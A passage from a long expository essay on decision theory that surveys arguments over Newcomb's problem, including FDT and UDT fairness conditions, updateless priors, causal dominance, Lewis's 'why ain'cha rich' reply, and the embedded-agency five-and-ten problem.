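No decision theory does best in every possible problem. For example, someone might give a million dollars to anyone who follows EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in *fair problems*, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem at hand.

Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard. The predictor fills the opaque box for anyone it expects to take only that box, whether she follows FDT, follows EDT or dislikes transparent boxes. The standard excludes a predictor that scans people's brains and fines them for accepting CDT. It also excludes one that rewards people for using the rule "choose the option that comes first in the alphabet", unless it would reward the same choice equally if made for another reason.

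The whole approach depends on the condition, because the expected payoff can be a function of the policy only if people with the same policy face the same prospects. If the eccentric pays Helen based on her reasons, we can't calculate V(π) from π alone.

Fairness also excludes rewards in one problem for behaviour in another, such as a benefactor's gift of a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This exclusion is harder to justify for someone who wants the best policy overall. Taking both boxes would be the better policy for a person who expected to meet the benefactor more often than Newcomb's predictor. As with AIXI, the best policy depends on which environments are included and how much each one counts.

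Yudkowsky and Soares don't have a formal definition of fairness, and they describe a case that is a problem for their informal one. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and fines anybody who acts as the copy does. The fine depends only on the act, but the FDT agent always pays it, while a CDT agent might not. Yudkowsky and Soares think the proper comparison would give each agent a copy of itself to differ from, but they know of no general way to make this translation. The original game still has a best policy, which is to act differently from the copy. The example therefore threatens the claim that FDT finds the best policy in every fair problem, but not the idea of looking for the best policy.

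### Greene's defence of success-first theories

Greene calls theories "success-first" if they aim at a closer connection between rationality and doing well. He compares the decision theorist to a researcher testing a drug, who varies one thing, the independent variable, and observes its effect on another. The decision theorist's experiments are imaginary, and their results follow from the description of the problem.

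Newcomb's problem allows two experiments. If we vary the *act* and hold the prediction constant, everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than she would have gotten by taking one. If we vary people's *decision theory* and let the predictor examine them, those whose theory recommends one box usually get the million. Greene concludes that the two sides disagree about which of these is the independent variable. On his account, a person can favour taking one box and still care only about causes and effects.

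There is an obvious difficulty, because decision theory is about what an agent should do given her beliefs, and an experiment measures what really happens. Greene's solution has three steps:

1. Describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the problem needs.
2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that her credences match the real chances.
3. Work out the average results there for different acts or different decision theories.

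He points out that philosophers already do this when they say that people who take one box tend to be richer. Nozick's original story specifies only that the participant has enormous confidence in the predictor, which implies nothing about what anyone actually earns.

Besides accurate beliefs, Greene requires that the agent have unlimited thinking power and that rewards not depend on which decision theory it uses, a condition close to fairness. He says that judging a theory without the condition on rewards would be like rejecting a good flu treatment because someone had poisoned all the patients who received it.

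The experiments alone don't show which variable matters for rationality. Greene chooses decision theories mainly because weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep a person from her goals, and it would be odd if rationality did too. He also appeals to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied a game in which two people in separate rooms win a prize if both say "heads" or both say "tails". Choosing at random wins half the time, but most people say "heads", so they do better. Schelling held that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, whatever its justification. A causal decision theorist could agree about Schelling's game, where saying "heads" is the best response to what the other person will probably say, and still reject taking only one box in Newcomb's problem.

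Greene's defence also covers fewer cases than FDT does. His experiment begins when the agent can adopt a decision theory, so that the theory can affect the result. If the predictor made its forecast before Helen was born, he thinks comparing people with different theories would test whatever produced those people rather than their rationality. An FDT agent would take one box in that case too, provided the forecast depended on the output of its decision function.

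### A prior that experience never corrects

AIXI drops any program that predicts an observation incorrectly. A UDT agent keeps its original weights, and an FDT agent keeps its original probabilities and changes only the node it intervenes on. In most decisions, keeping the original weights or probabilities makes no difference. If an observation rules out a possible world, and nothing in that world depends on how the agent would respond to the observation, then that world adds the same amount to the value of every response and doesn't affect which is best. A ruled-out world affects the decision only if someone in it would reward or punish the agent for what it does in the actual world.

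In counterfactual mugging, the refuted hypothesis is that a fair coin landed the other way, and the prior accurately gave it even odds. Suppose instead that no one tossed a coin. A stranger asks the agent for $100, and the agent's prior gave a 2% chance to another world in which a benefactor pays $10,000 to agents who would give this stranger the money. Under that prior, handing over the $100 has an expected value of 0.02 × 10,000 − 0.98 × 100 = $102, so a UDT agent pays, even with conclusive evidence that the benefactor doesn't exist. An agent that updated would reduce the 2% as evidence came in, and refuse once it fell below about 1%.

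Cole Wyeth makes this objection in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. He argues that a prior is just a mistaken belief unless it captures something about reality. We can usually tolerate mistaken priors because people with different reasonable priors tend to agree after enough evidence, but a mistaken prior might lead an updateless agent to follow a bad strategy forever. He has also compared the agent's losses to a tax paid to universes that we know are not our own. Someone designing an agent to succeed in this universe has good reason not to build an updateless one.

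It is also unclear how early the prior should be. Wyeth discussed this with updateless decision theorists for a week at a conference and found no agreement. The strongest version uses a prior from before the agent existed, because someone may have studied its code when deciding whether to create it. But a prior that early can include nothing about the universe except what the agent could work out by pure reason. Dai suggested that a general decision theory should by default consider every mathematical structure, since we can't rule out that all of them exist. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe in such a multiverse, and doubts that agents concerned with it would compete well against agents that care only about this universe.

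A further problem with Dai's version is that the prior includes beliefs about mathematics, so an agent might act for ever on an early mathematical mistake. Some people sympathetic to UDT would let the agent update on its own calculations but not on what it observes. Critics reply that the line between calculation and observation may not be sharp, and that other agents might exploit an agent that updates on its calculations.

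Yudkowsky denies that updateless agents refuse to learn. In his view, learning means responding to new information as one's earlier self would have wanted in that situation. Dai's urn example shows that such an agent can use evidence very well. But the agent's earlier self decides which evidence the agent will act on, and in the example of the stranger, that earlier self was badly wrong about the benefactor.

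Supporters also argue that agents with other decision theories would want to stop updating if they could. A CDT or EDT agent that expected to face counterfactual mugging would rewrite itself to pay on heads, so it seems simpler to build a UDT agent from the start. Wyeth accepts the premise but points out that an agent rewriting itself today would use everything it had learned so far. He sees no strong reason for it to undo those updates.

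A cautious prior might repair UDT by making nearly all commitments look bad until the agent knows a great deal. Wyeth would like to see such a prior, but does not know of one. He also suggests using EDT, with all one's present knowledge, to choose a policy for the future. He admits that this could fail in the same way if the agent were free to rewrite itself as soon as it started running.

Using a later prior protects the agent from its early mistakes but gives up some of the winnings that made policies attractive. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and Helen first chooses a policy at two o'clock, after seeing a million dollars in one of them. If she uses everything she knows, she will take both boxes. If she instead used the beliefs she had at eleven, she would leave the $1,000, and a predictor who could foresee this at noon would have had a reason to put the million in the box.

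## The view that Newcomb's problem asks what to do after the prediction

Helen chooses at two o'clock, an hour after the predictor filled the boxes. Many philosophers think that Newcomb's problem is about what she should do then. She can take one box or both, but she can't change the kind of person she was at noon. Choosing a policy at eleven would be a different problem with different options.

### The dominance argument

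Nozick's argument for taking both boxes is that Helen would be $1,000 better off with both, whether the opaque box is full or empty. She doesn't need to know how likely each case is or how good the predictor is. A friend standing behind the boxes who could see into the opaque one would hope that she took both, whatever he saw.

But reasoning by cases can go wrong. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe a moviegoer who meets a trustworthy extortionist in a parking lot. He will smash her windshield unless she pays him $10. When she comes back, the windshield will be either broken or unbroken, and in either case she would rather have kept her $10. But she should obviously pay, because a new windshield costs $1,000 and her payment determines whether she needs one. The argument therefore works only if the agent knows she can't influence which case she is in. Helen meets this condition,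 but the moviegoer doesn't. The resulting principle, which Spencer and Wells call *causal dominance*, forbids choosing an option if another would do better in every one of a set of possible states that the agent can't influence.

A causal analysis of this kind appears in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that a person weighing an act should ask what would happen if she performed it. They therefore use the probabilities of statements of the form "if I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen", written a □→ c:

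U(a) = Σ P(a □→ c) × u(c), summed over the possible outcomes c

Helen knows that the contents of the box don't depend on her act. She therefore gives the same probability, q, to "if I were to take one box, I would get $1,000,000" and "if I were to take both, I would get $1,001,000", since each is true if the box is full and false if it is empty. This gives us CDT's calculation again, and taking both is better by $1,000.

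The result depends on how we read "if I were to". In *Two-boxing is irrational*, Noonan describes a man obsessive about sleeping for eight hours, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. We would naturally say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. This is a *backtracking* reading, which adjusts the past to fit the imagined present. On this reading, if Helen were to take one box, the predictor would have forecast one box, and the million would be there. Gibbard and Harper exclude backtracking. Noonan doubts that ordinary English supports this exclusion, but is willing to let them stipulate what they mean. The argument for taking both boxes then assumes that conditionals with this stipulated meaning are the right guide to action.

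Spencer and Wells favour taking both boxes, but they think causal dominance is false. In one of their examples, an agent can press a white or a black button, each connected to a box. A predictor has put $100 in the white box if it expects her to press black, and in the black box if it expects her to press white. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand, but the predictor is 90% accurate about right-handed presses and only 50% accurate about left-handed ones. Wherever the money is, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left. Yet right-handed pressers average $15 and left-handed pressers $50, and Spencer and Wells think the agent should use her left hand.

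Their own argument for taking both boxes rests on the claim that an agent can be guided by the aim of getting the most money only if she can know which option would achieve it, and could still know this supposing she chose that option. Helen can know that taking both boxes would get her more than taking one, and deciding to take both doesn't undermine this knowledge. The person at the buttons has no such stable knowledge, because if she settles on white with her right hand, she has reason to think that the money is in the black box. This argument covers fewer cases than Nozick's, and it lets a two-boxer admit that a predictor's accuracy sometimes matters.

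### Good dispositions and rational acts

Someone who takes both boxes can still wish she had the one-boxer's disposition. Gauthier claimed that acting on a rational disposition is also rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit replied with a story about threats. Richard Chappell retells it in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* with two neighbours, Tom and Joe.

Tom always carries out his threats, whatever the cost to himself, and everyone can see this about him. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them. Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, whatever the cost, and everyone can see this about him too. Tom leaves him alone until one day he has a mental glitch and threatens Joe again. Joe ignores the threat, and Tom sets off the bomb.

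Taking the pill was sensible, but ignoring the last threat looks disastrously foolish. Chappell concludes that a disposition can be desirable even when it is irrational to act on it. He uses this against Yudkowsky's claim that a rational person never envies someone else's mere choices. According to Chappell, a two-boxer doesn't envy the one-boxer's choice, but wishes she'd had the one-boxer's disposition when the predictor examined her, and had then unexpectedly taken both boxes.

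Chappell also mentions a demon who tortures anyone who is too rational, and a reward for honestly believing the conclusion of a bad argument. A commenter objected that these cases punish or reward the way people think, whereas the problems that interest supporters of UDT depend only on what people would do. This is a good objection to the demon case, which Yudkowsky and Soares's fairness condition also excludes. But it doesn't apply to the story of Tom and Joe, because Tom cares only about whether Joe would give in.

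A more important difference is that Joe can see that his disposition has failed, since it was supposed to prevent threats and he is facing one. If Helen is disposed to take one box, she has no such sign of failure and can expect to find a million dollars. Joe is more like someone who can see that the opaque box is empty and still leaves the $1,000 behind. The story therefore makes acting on a good disposition look worse than it is in the standard Newcomb's problem. But the timing is similar, because Joe's disposition could protect him only until Tom made the threat, and Helen's could affect the forecast only until the predictor had finished examining her. On a causal view, acting on the disposition after that gains them nothing, and Joe loses his life or Helen loses $1,000.

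A defender of policies could insist that Joe should ignore the threat, if such glitches are rare enough that ignoring threats is the best policy overall. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) traces Gauthier's retreat from it. Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that it would make our lives go better. He later added that we must still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. Parfit replied that a disposition might have saved someone's life in the past but be about to kill him now. He suggested that Gauthier should instead say that it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better now. On a causal reckoning, this version no longer supports taking one box, because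 Helen would be $1,000 better off if she lost her disposition at half past one.

In another of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. While the drug lasts, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber saw him take the drug, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, burning them is still rational because it results from an advantageous disposition. The view that one should follow the best policy handles this case better. A policy gives an act for every situation, and refusing to open the safe while leaving the manuscripts alone is a better policy than the one the drug produces, although no drug will give the man that better policy.

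Parfit points out that the ordinary theory of self-interest, which judges each act by its expected benefit to the agent, also implies that we should acquire the most useful dispositions. It and Gauthier's theory disagree only about whether acting on those dispositions is rational. The ordinary theory might even imply that we should believe Gauthier's theory, if believing it would be good for us. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with observing that this wouldn't support Gauthier's theory. If the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict. If the ordinary theory is false, its implications about what we should believe don't matter. A causal decision theorist can give the same reply when CDT recommends becoming someone who doesn't follow CDT.

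### What CDT recommends before the prediction

According to CDT, Helen should become a reliable one-boxer at eleven, before the predictor examines her. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the change is worth any price below $799,000. People who disagree about what Helen should do at two o'clock can therefore agree about how to design an agent, as long as nobody has yet examined the design or anything that would reveal it.

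CDT's advice is different after noon. Suppose Helen first gets a chance to rewrite herself at half past twelve. The predictor has already examined her, so becoming a one-boxer can't put a million dollars in the box, and it would cost her $1,000. If she follows CDT, she will refuse, and she would pay up to $1,000 to prevent someone else from making the change. She would refuse even if the predictor could work out at noon whether she would rewrite herself, because her decision still has no effect on the forecast.

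*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a similar example, in which an agent will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Before the copying, CDT recommends rewriting the agent's program to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, it recommends defecting, because changing one copy has no effect on the other. Soares and Fallenstein agree that an outsider who could reprogram the agent at that stage should make it defect. They object to CDT's advice to the agent itself, because CDT doesn't account for the copy reasoning the same way and reaching the same decision.

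An agent that rewrites itself on CDT's advice therefore doesn't become an FDT agent. Some writers call its successor "Son of CDT". The Arbital article *Son of CDT* says that this successor takes one box if the predictor examined it after the original agent wrote its program, but takes both if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out what successor it would write. Any agents that the successor creates will also use the moment when the original agent wrote the successor's program as the cutoff.

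The dividing line follows from how CDT compares programs. When the original agent considers which successor to write, it counts only the effects of writing each one. A prediction made before the successor is written isn't one of those effects, so the agent sees no benefit in a successor that would give up $1,000 because of that prediction.

Soares and Fallenstein think that this could be expensive. They imagine a researcher who has obtained the original program of a wealthy AI. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI can rewrite itself after the researcher obtains the program but before the researcher decides. If the researcher could tell from the original program that the AI would make itself refuse, the researcher wouldn't blackmail it. But an AI that follows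 CDT treats the version the researcher is studying as separate from itself, so it assumes its decision can't affect what the researcher concludes. If the blackmail is coming anyway, being unable to pay would cost the AI an extra $50 million. It therefore leaves its program alone, and if it were certain that the other version would do the same, it would pay $49 million to avoid the change.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that we can't rely on a CDT agent to repair its own way of making decisions. A causal decision theorist could answer that the agent is making the best of a situation it can no longer influence. The same disagreement arises over the money people win in Newcomb's problem.

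### Lewis on why two-boxers aren't rich

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million dollars, because the million wasn't there when they chose. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, to avoid suggesting that the choice causes the reward.

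He would have liked one-boxers to accept this moral too. They might do so if a predictor could turn the tables on them by rewarding people who violate EDT. Lewis therefore imagines a predictor who announces that he will leave a million dollars only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. If EDT calls neither choice irrational, he will leave nothing. As before, the other box contains $1,000, and the person choosing is almost certain that the prediction is correct. There are three possibilities:

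- EDT calls taking one box irrational. The million is then almost certainly there if she takes one box and missing if she takes both. But in that case EDT favours taking one box.
- EDT calls taking both boxes irrational. The million is then almost certainly there if she takes both and missing if she takes one. But in that case EDT favours taking both.
- EDT ranks the choices equally. The million is then never there, and taking both is better by $1,000, so EDT doesn't rank them equally.

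Each possibility contradicts itself, so no such problem can exist. If the predictor convincingly announces that he will richly reward a choice, that choice becomes rational by EDT's standard. A person who accepts EDT can't expect, when she chooses, to get less money by following it, so she can keep treating riches as a sign of rationality. Lewis, who still thinks that riches prove nothing, calls this a standoff.

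Some people suggested to Lewis that the new problem was possible. A follower of EDT might reason that because she will do the rational thing, the million is almost certainly missing, and so she should take both boxes. If she is certain that she won't take just one box, the probability of a million given that she does is undefined, and the first contradiction disappears. Lewis replied that someone who is still deliberating isn't yet sure what she will do. If she were sure, EDT would no longer distinguish a rational choice from an irrational one.

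Lewis's proof covers only what a person expects at the moment of choice. It doesn't show that winnings are a good test of rationality, and a causal decision theorist can say that EDT passes the test because it uses the same conditional probabilities as the test does. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, think that neither side can win this exchange. A two-boxer can ask the one-boxer why she isn't richer, since she could have taken another $1,000. They quote James Joyce's complaint that asking why a two-boxer isn't rich doesn't answer the question of why the one-boxer didn't take the extra thousand. But a one-boxer can reply that only people who irrationally take both boxes can get the full $1,001,000, and that hardly any of them do.

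### Which comparisons of winnings are fair

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who took one box and won a million dollars, and Chloe, who took both and won a thousand. The predictor is right 90% of the time. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game with two transparent boxes, in which both women saw that the box for the million was empty. Another contestant, Fred, saw a million dollars and took only that, leaving $1,000 behind. Erica agrees that Fred made a mistake, although he ended up richer than she did. Chloe says that Erica's riches are therefore no evidence that she chose well.

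Gallow credits this reply to Gibbard and Harper. Erica answers, as the philosopher Arif Ahmed does, that a fair comparison requires people to have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. She knew her box was empty and Fred knew his was full, so they faced different choices, whereas she and Chloe faced the same choice with the opaque box. This answer defends EDT, but someone who takes one box because it is the best policy doesn't need it, since she thinks Fred was right to leave the $1,000.

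Erica then proposes comparing average winnings over many repetitions of the same choice, which removes the effect of luck. Chloe objects that Erica will have more money in front of her. Gallow's 2019 draft of *Riches and Rationality* has her add that if earlier choices don't affect later forecasts, the predictor could make every forecast before the first round. A player's choices would then have no influence on how often she found a full box. Gallow's formulas give these averages:

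| | If the million is there as often as a one-boxer expects | If the million is there as often as a two-boxer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Taking one box earns | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Taking both boxes earns | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares $900,000 with $101,000, so she has to assume that a person deserves credit for the opportunities that her choice is evidence of. Chloe compares the figures within a column, where taking both always earns $1,000 more, so she has to assume that a fair test gives both players the same opportunities. Spencer and Wells make the same assumption as Chloe when they say that one-boxers choose unwisely in rich rooms and two-boxers choose wisely in poor ones. In their game with the buttons, every room contains $105, so Spencer and Wells do count right-handed players' lower winnings against those players.

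But Chloe's comparison makes both choices seem irrational when the contestants choose between a black door and a white door. The predictor has put $100 behind whichever door it expects them not to choose, and it is right 80% of the time. Someone who always chooses black averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by choosing white on those same occasions. The same is true with the colours reversed. Chloe tries choosing each door half the time, which seems to give her an average of $50 because the money is then behind each door equally often. Erica points out that the predictor can also foresee which door Chloe ends up choosing, so she will still average only $20.

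Chloe's eventual solution is to measure how much money each choice squanders:

Loss from *a* = (average winnings from the alternative on the occasions when one chooses *a*) − (average winnings from *a* on those occasions)

Chloe calls a choice irrational if its loss is greater than the alternative's. Each door has a loss of $60, so either is permissible. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has a loss of $1,000 and taking both has a loss of −$1,000. She concludes that the wealth a choice creates indicates whether it is rational, and that the wealth a person ends up with is a poor guide to this.

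Chloe accepts that her theory can predictably make people poorer. Suppose that envelope Y always contains $20, and that envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the contestant to take Y and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time. People who take X average $10, which is $10 less than they would have got from Y. People who take Y get $20, which is $70 less than they would have averaged by taking X. Chloe recommends X because its shortfall is smaller, even though people who take it average half as much. Erica thinks this is silly. Anyone who agrees with Erica has a reason to reject Chloe's measure, but could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the reason that Spencer and Wells give.

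### What a two-boxer could be aiming at

Noonan argues for taking one box without appealing to policies or long runs. He asks what someone who has decided to take both boxes, but hasn't yet done so, could be aiming for. The aim can't be to get the most money, because this person expects people who take one box to get more. It can't be just to get more than nothing, because taking one box would almost certainly achieve that too. The person can say only that he will get more than he *would* get if he *were* to take one box.

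Noonan thinks an aim of this kind justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it produces an aim that the agent can state without the "would". His example is a man who wants to do better in any deal than his rival would have done. The man can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and he believes his rival would have made $1 million. So he now aims to make more than $1 million. This gives him a reason to reject the easy deal, but no reason to choose between the other two.

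The same step fails in Newcomb's problem. The two-boxer now believes that the opaque box is empty, so he would get nothing if he were to take one box. He therefore aims to get more than nothing. But he has believed all along that he will get a million dollars if he takes one box, and Noonan says that deciding to take both gives him no reason to deny this. A one-boxer can say that she is aiming for a million dollars, which she doesn't expect to get by taking both.

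Noonan contrasts this with David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would benefit from the other's help, but the first to help knows that he will get none in return. Noonan says that refusing to help is rational there because the farmer can state his aim as having a day of leisure.

A two-boxer might reply that he also has a plain aim, to have the $1,000 in the transparent box. But if he cares only about how much money he has, it is hard to see why he should want those particular dollars when he expects taking one box to go with having far more. He might also point out that once he is certain of taking both boxes, the probability of his getting a million given that he takes one is undefined. Noonan accepts this, but says the probability hasn't gone down, and stays as high as before if the two-boxer is even slightly unsure what he will do.

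The simplest reply is to reject Noonan's principle. Causal decision theorists hold that choosing well consists of comparing what one would get from each available act, and that this comparison needs no further aim. Noonan recognises that a two-boxer can say this. But a two-boxer who does must be content with doing better than he would have done otherwise, while expecting to leave with $1,000 and believing that if he takes one box he will leave with $1 million.

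## The view that Newcomb's problem is about agents inside their environment

Both sides compare what happens if Helen takes one box with what happens if she takes both, although she will do only one. On another view, Newcomb's problem is hard because we have no theory of how an agent that is part of the world can make this comparison. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for this view in *Embedded Agency*.

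### An agent with no function to maximise

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Emmy, their agent inside her own environment, with Alexei, who plays a video game. The game is a function that turns a sequence of button presses into a sequence of images. Alexei can work out what each sequence of presses would produce and choose the best without ever having to think about himself. AIXI is an agent like Alexei.

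Emmy has no such function, because her own choice is one more fact about her world. If she imagines a different action and leaves everything else alone, she gets a world in which her brain decides one thing and her hand does another. If she changes other facts too, she needs a rule for how much to change.

The world may also contain other things that work the way Helen does. Demski and Garrabrant describe two robots with the same program and the same experiences, and ask whether the first should act as if it controlled both. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of Helen is like the second robot. Perhaps an agent controls an exact copy of itself completely and a rough model much less, but Demski and Garrabrant don't know how to make this precise.

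They think we overlook the difficulty because we look at decision problems from outside. When we write one down, we leave a hole for the agent, try different agents in it and see how each one does. Comparing policies this way is easy because we did most of the work when we made the hole. At two o'clock Helen has to do that work herself, and she can't observe how the contents of the boxes would vary with her choice.

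### The five-and-ten problem

Newcomb's problem isn't needed to show the difficulty. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and wants only money. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent, A, that knows its own program and the program of its universe, U. The universe runs A and pays out whatever A returns. The agent works as follows:

1. It searches for a long but limited time for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns *x*, and if A returns 10, then U returns *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10.
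2. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with *x* greater than *y*, it returns 5.
3. Otherwise, it returns 10.

If this agent searches for long enough, it takes the five, although we would expect it to find no such proof and take the ten.

Part of the reason is that "if" has a weak meaning in formal logic. A conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so any conditional with a false first part is true. The other part of the reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

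Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0". The proof has six steps:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent will then find a proof with *x* greater than *y*, and return 5.
3. The universe will return 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent will not return 10, so the second half of P is a conditional with a false first part, and is also true.
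5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this, because it knows both programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

This proof contains no mistake. The agent takes the five because it has proved that if it takes the ten it gets nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*. More thinking won't help the agent, since what it has proved is true.

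Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example may look rigged, because its agent returns 5 when it finds a proof and 10 when it doesn't. They also consider a fairer agent, which looks for any proof about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest. This agent takes the 10 because the sensible proofs are very short. But if someone rewrites the universe's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the sensible proofs get longer but the spurious ones hardly change in length. The agent may then find a spurious proof first.

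*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) shows how the result depends on the order of the search. Its agent tests possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order, records the first one it can prove, and takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Suppose it tests 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five. If it were provable that the agent doesn't take the ten, it would also be provable that taking the ten pays 0. The agent would then record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and take the five. So if "the agent doesn't take the ten" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable. Benson-Tilsen's general result implies that this agent takes the five exactly when the first payoff it tests for the ten is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tests for the five.

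This argument works only if the agent knows its own search order. Otherwise, it can't infer from a proof's existence that it will find that proof before any other.

### Attempts to repair the agent

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that people call "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. As long as its formal system proves only truths, the agent will never find such a proof, because taking the action would make the conclusion false. This rules out spurious proofs that start by showing that the agent won't take the ten.

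Benson-Tilsen gets the same effect by having his agent test the highest possible payoff first for every action. If the agent could prove it won't take an action, that action would then look like the best one available. He also proves that for agents of this simple kind, no other search order guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are. But he doesn't much like the rule, because it deliberately damages the agent's knowledge of itself. An agent that could rewrite its own program might delete the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities.

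Another repair is to hide the agent's program from the part of the agent that looks for proofs. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* remarked that this works by restoring the barrier between the agent and the rest of the world. Benson-Tilsen rejects a similar shortcut, in which the agent calculates what other policies would earn in its place. This would give the right answer with the two bills, but he wants to understand agents that could work out that something else in the world is a copy of them.

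Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty about what an agent will do makes the calculation possible but not sensible. They are answering the suggestion that no real agent is certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. They imagine an agent that always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because it would be insane at the time. If it always goes left for that reason, it has made a mistake.

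The agent could instead force itself to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* examines this idea using a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that sets probabilities for mathematical statements through a market of simulated traders. Without forced trials, a rich trader can keep betting that the ten would pay badly if the agent took it. The agent never takes it, so the bets are always cancelled and the trader never loses. Forced trials make the trader lose money, and the agent learns to take the ten nearly every time.

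But forced trials fail when the agent's reward depends on a prediction of its choice. Suppose the agent gets a small reward for taking the ten and a much larger one if a predictor, which knows only what the agent knows, expects it to take the five. The predictor can't tell when a trial is coming, so a trial doesn't change its forecast. The agent therefore finds that taking the ten always earns it a little more, so it settles on the ten and loses the larger reward. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a job applicant whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. An isolated theft that nobody could have predicted might benefit the applicant, but being someone who steals would lose them the job.

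### When the agent's own method rules out the alternatives

The smoking lesion problem is another example of trouble with self-knowledge. In it, EDT seems to recommend not smoking because smokers are more likely to have the lesion. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 have the lesion, and 80% of them smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Then 80 smokers have the lesion and 180 don't, so a smoker has a 31% chance of having it, compared with under 3% for a non-smoker.

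Now suppose that everyone in the town follows EDT, has the same preferences and believes these figures. If the risk of cancer matters enough to them, nobody smokes, including the 100 people with the lesion, so the 80% figure is false. If they realise that they all reason alike, they will see that smoking is no sign of the lesion, and they will all smoke. The lesion makes no difference to who smokes in either case. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* quotes Demski's remark that the assumption that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke "is inconsistent with their being EDT agents". The only exception is when smoking and not smoking are exactly tied.

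Chris Leong suggests that the figures could instead describe other people, who don't follow EDT. A follower of EDT then has to decide whether the figures apply to her. She can't ignore all evidence about people who decide differently from her. Even if everyone who had ever jumped off a cliff had been drunk, a sober person should still expect to be hurt if she jumped. The two cases seem to differ because a jump leads to a fall however the jumper decided, while the lesion is linked to smoking only through whatever makes people decide to smoke. She could try to build this difference into her probabilities, but it is a fact about causes, which EDT was supposed to do without.

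Helen has the same trouble in Newcomb's problem if she is certain that she will follow CDT. *Clarifying logical counterfactuals* makes the point more generally. If an agent maximises utility, that determines what it will do unless there is a tie, so only one answer to "What should it do?" is consistent with the description. To recover the alternatives, we have to forget something about the agent, and it isn't obvious what.

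Partial ignorance isn't always enough either. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) describes Alice, who must choose one of *n* boxes. She believes that a predictor knows exactly how likely she thinks she is to choose each box, and has put the prize in the first box for which this probability is at most 1/*n*. Alice can work out which box that is, but she also thinks there is a chance of at least 1 − 1/*n* that she will choose a different one. With ten boxes, she is at least 90% confident that she will choose the wrong box. Hoang concludes that no decision procedure can guarantee the best act by the agent's own estimates. AIXI avoids this result because nothing in its environments can respond to the probabilities it assigns to its own actions.

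### Levi's thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that someone who is still deciding shouldn't predict her own choice. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) distinguishes two claims. The weak thesis is that a person choosing among options should regard each as a serious possibility. The strong thesis is that she shouldn't assign any probabilities to them.

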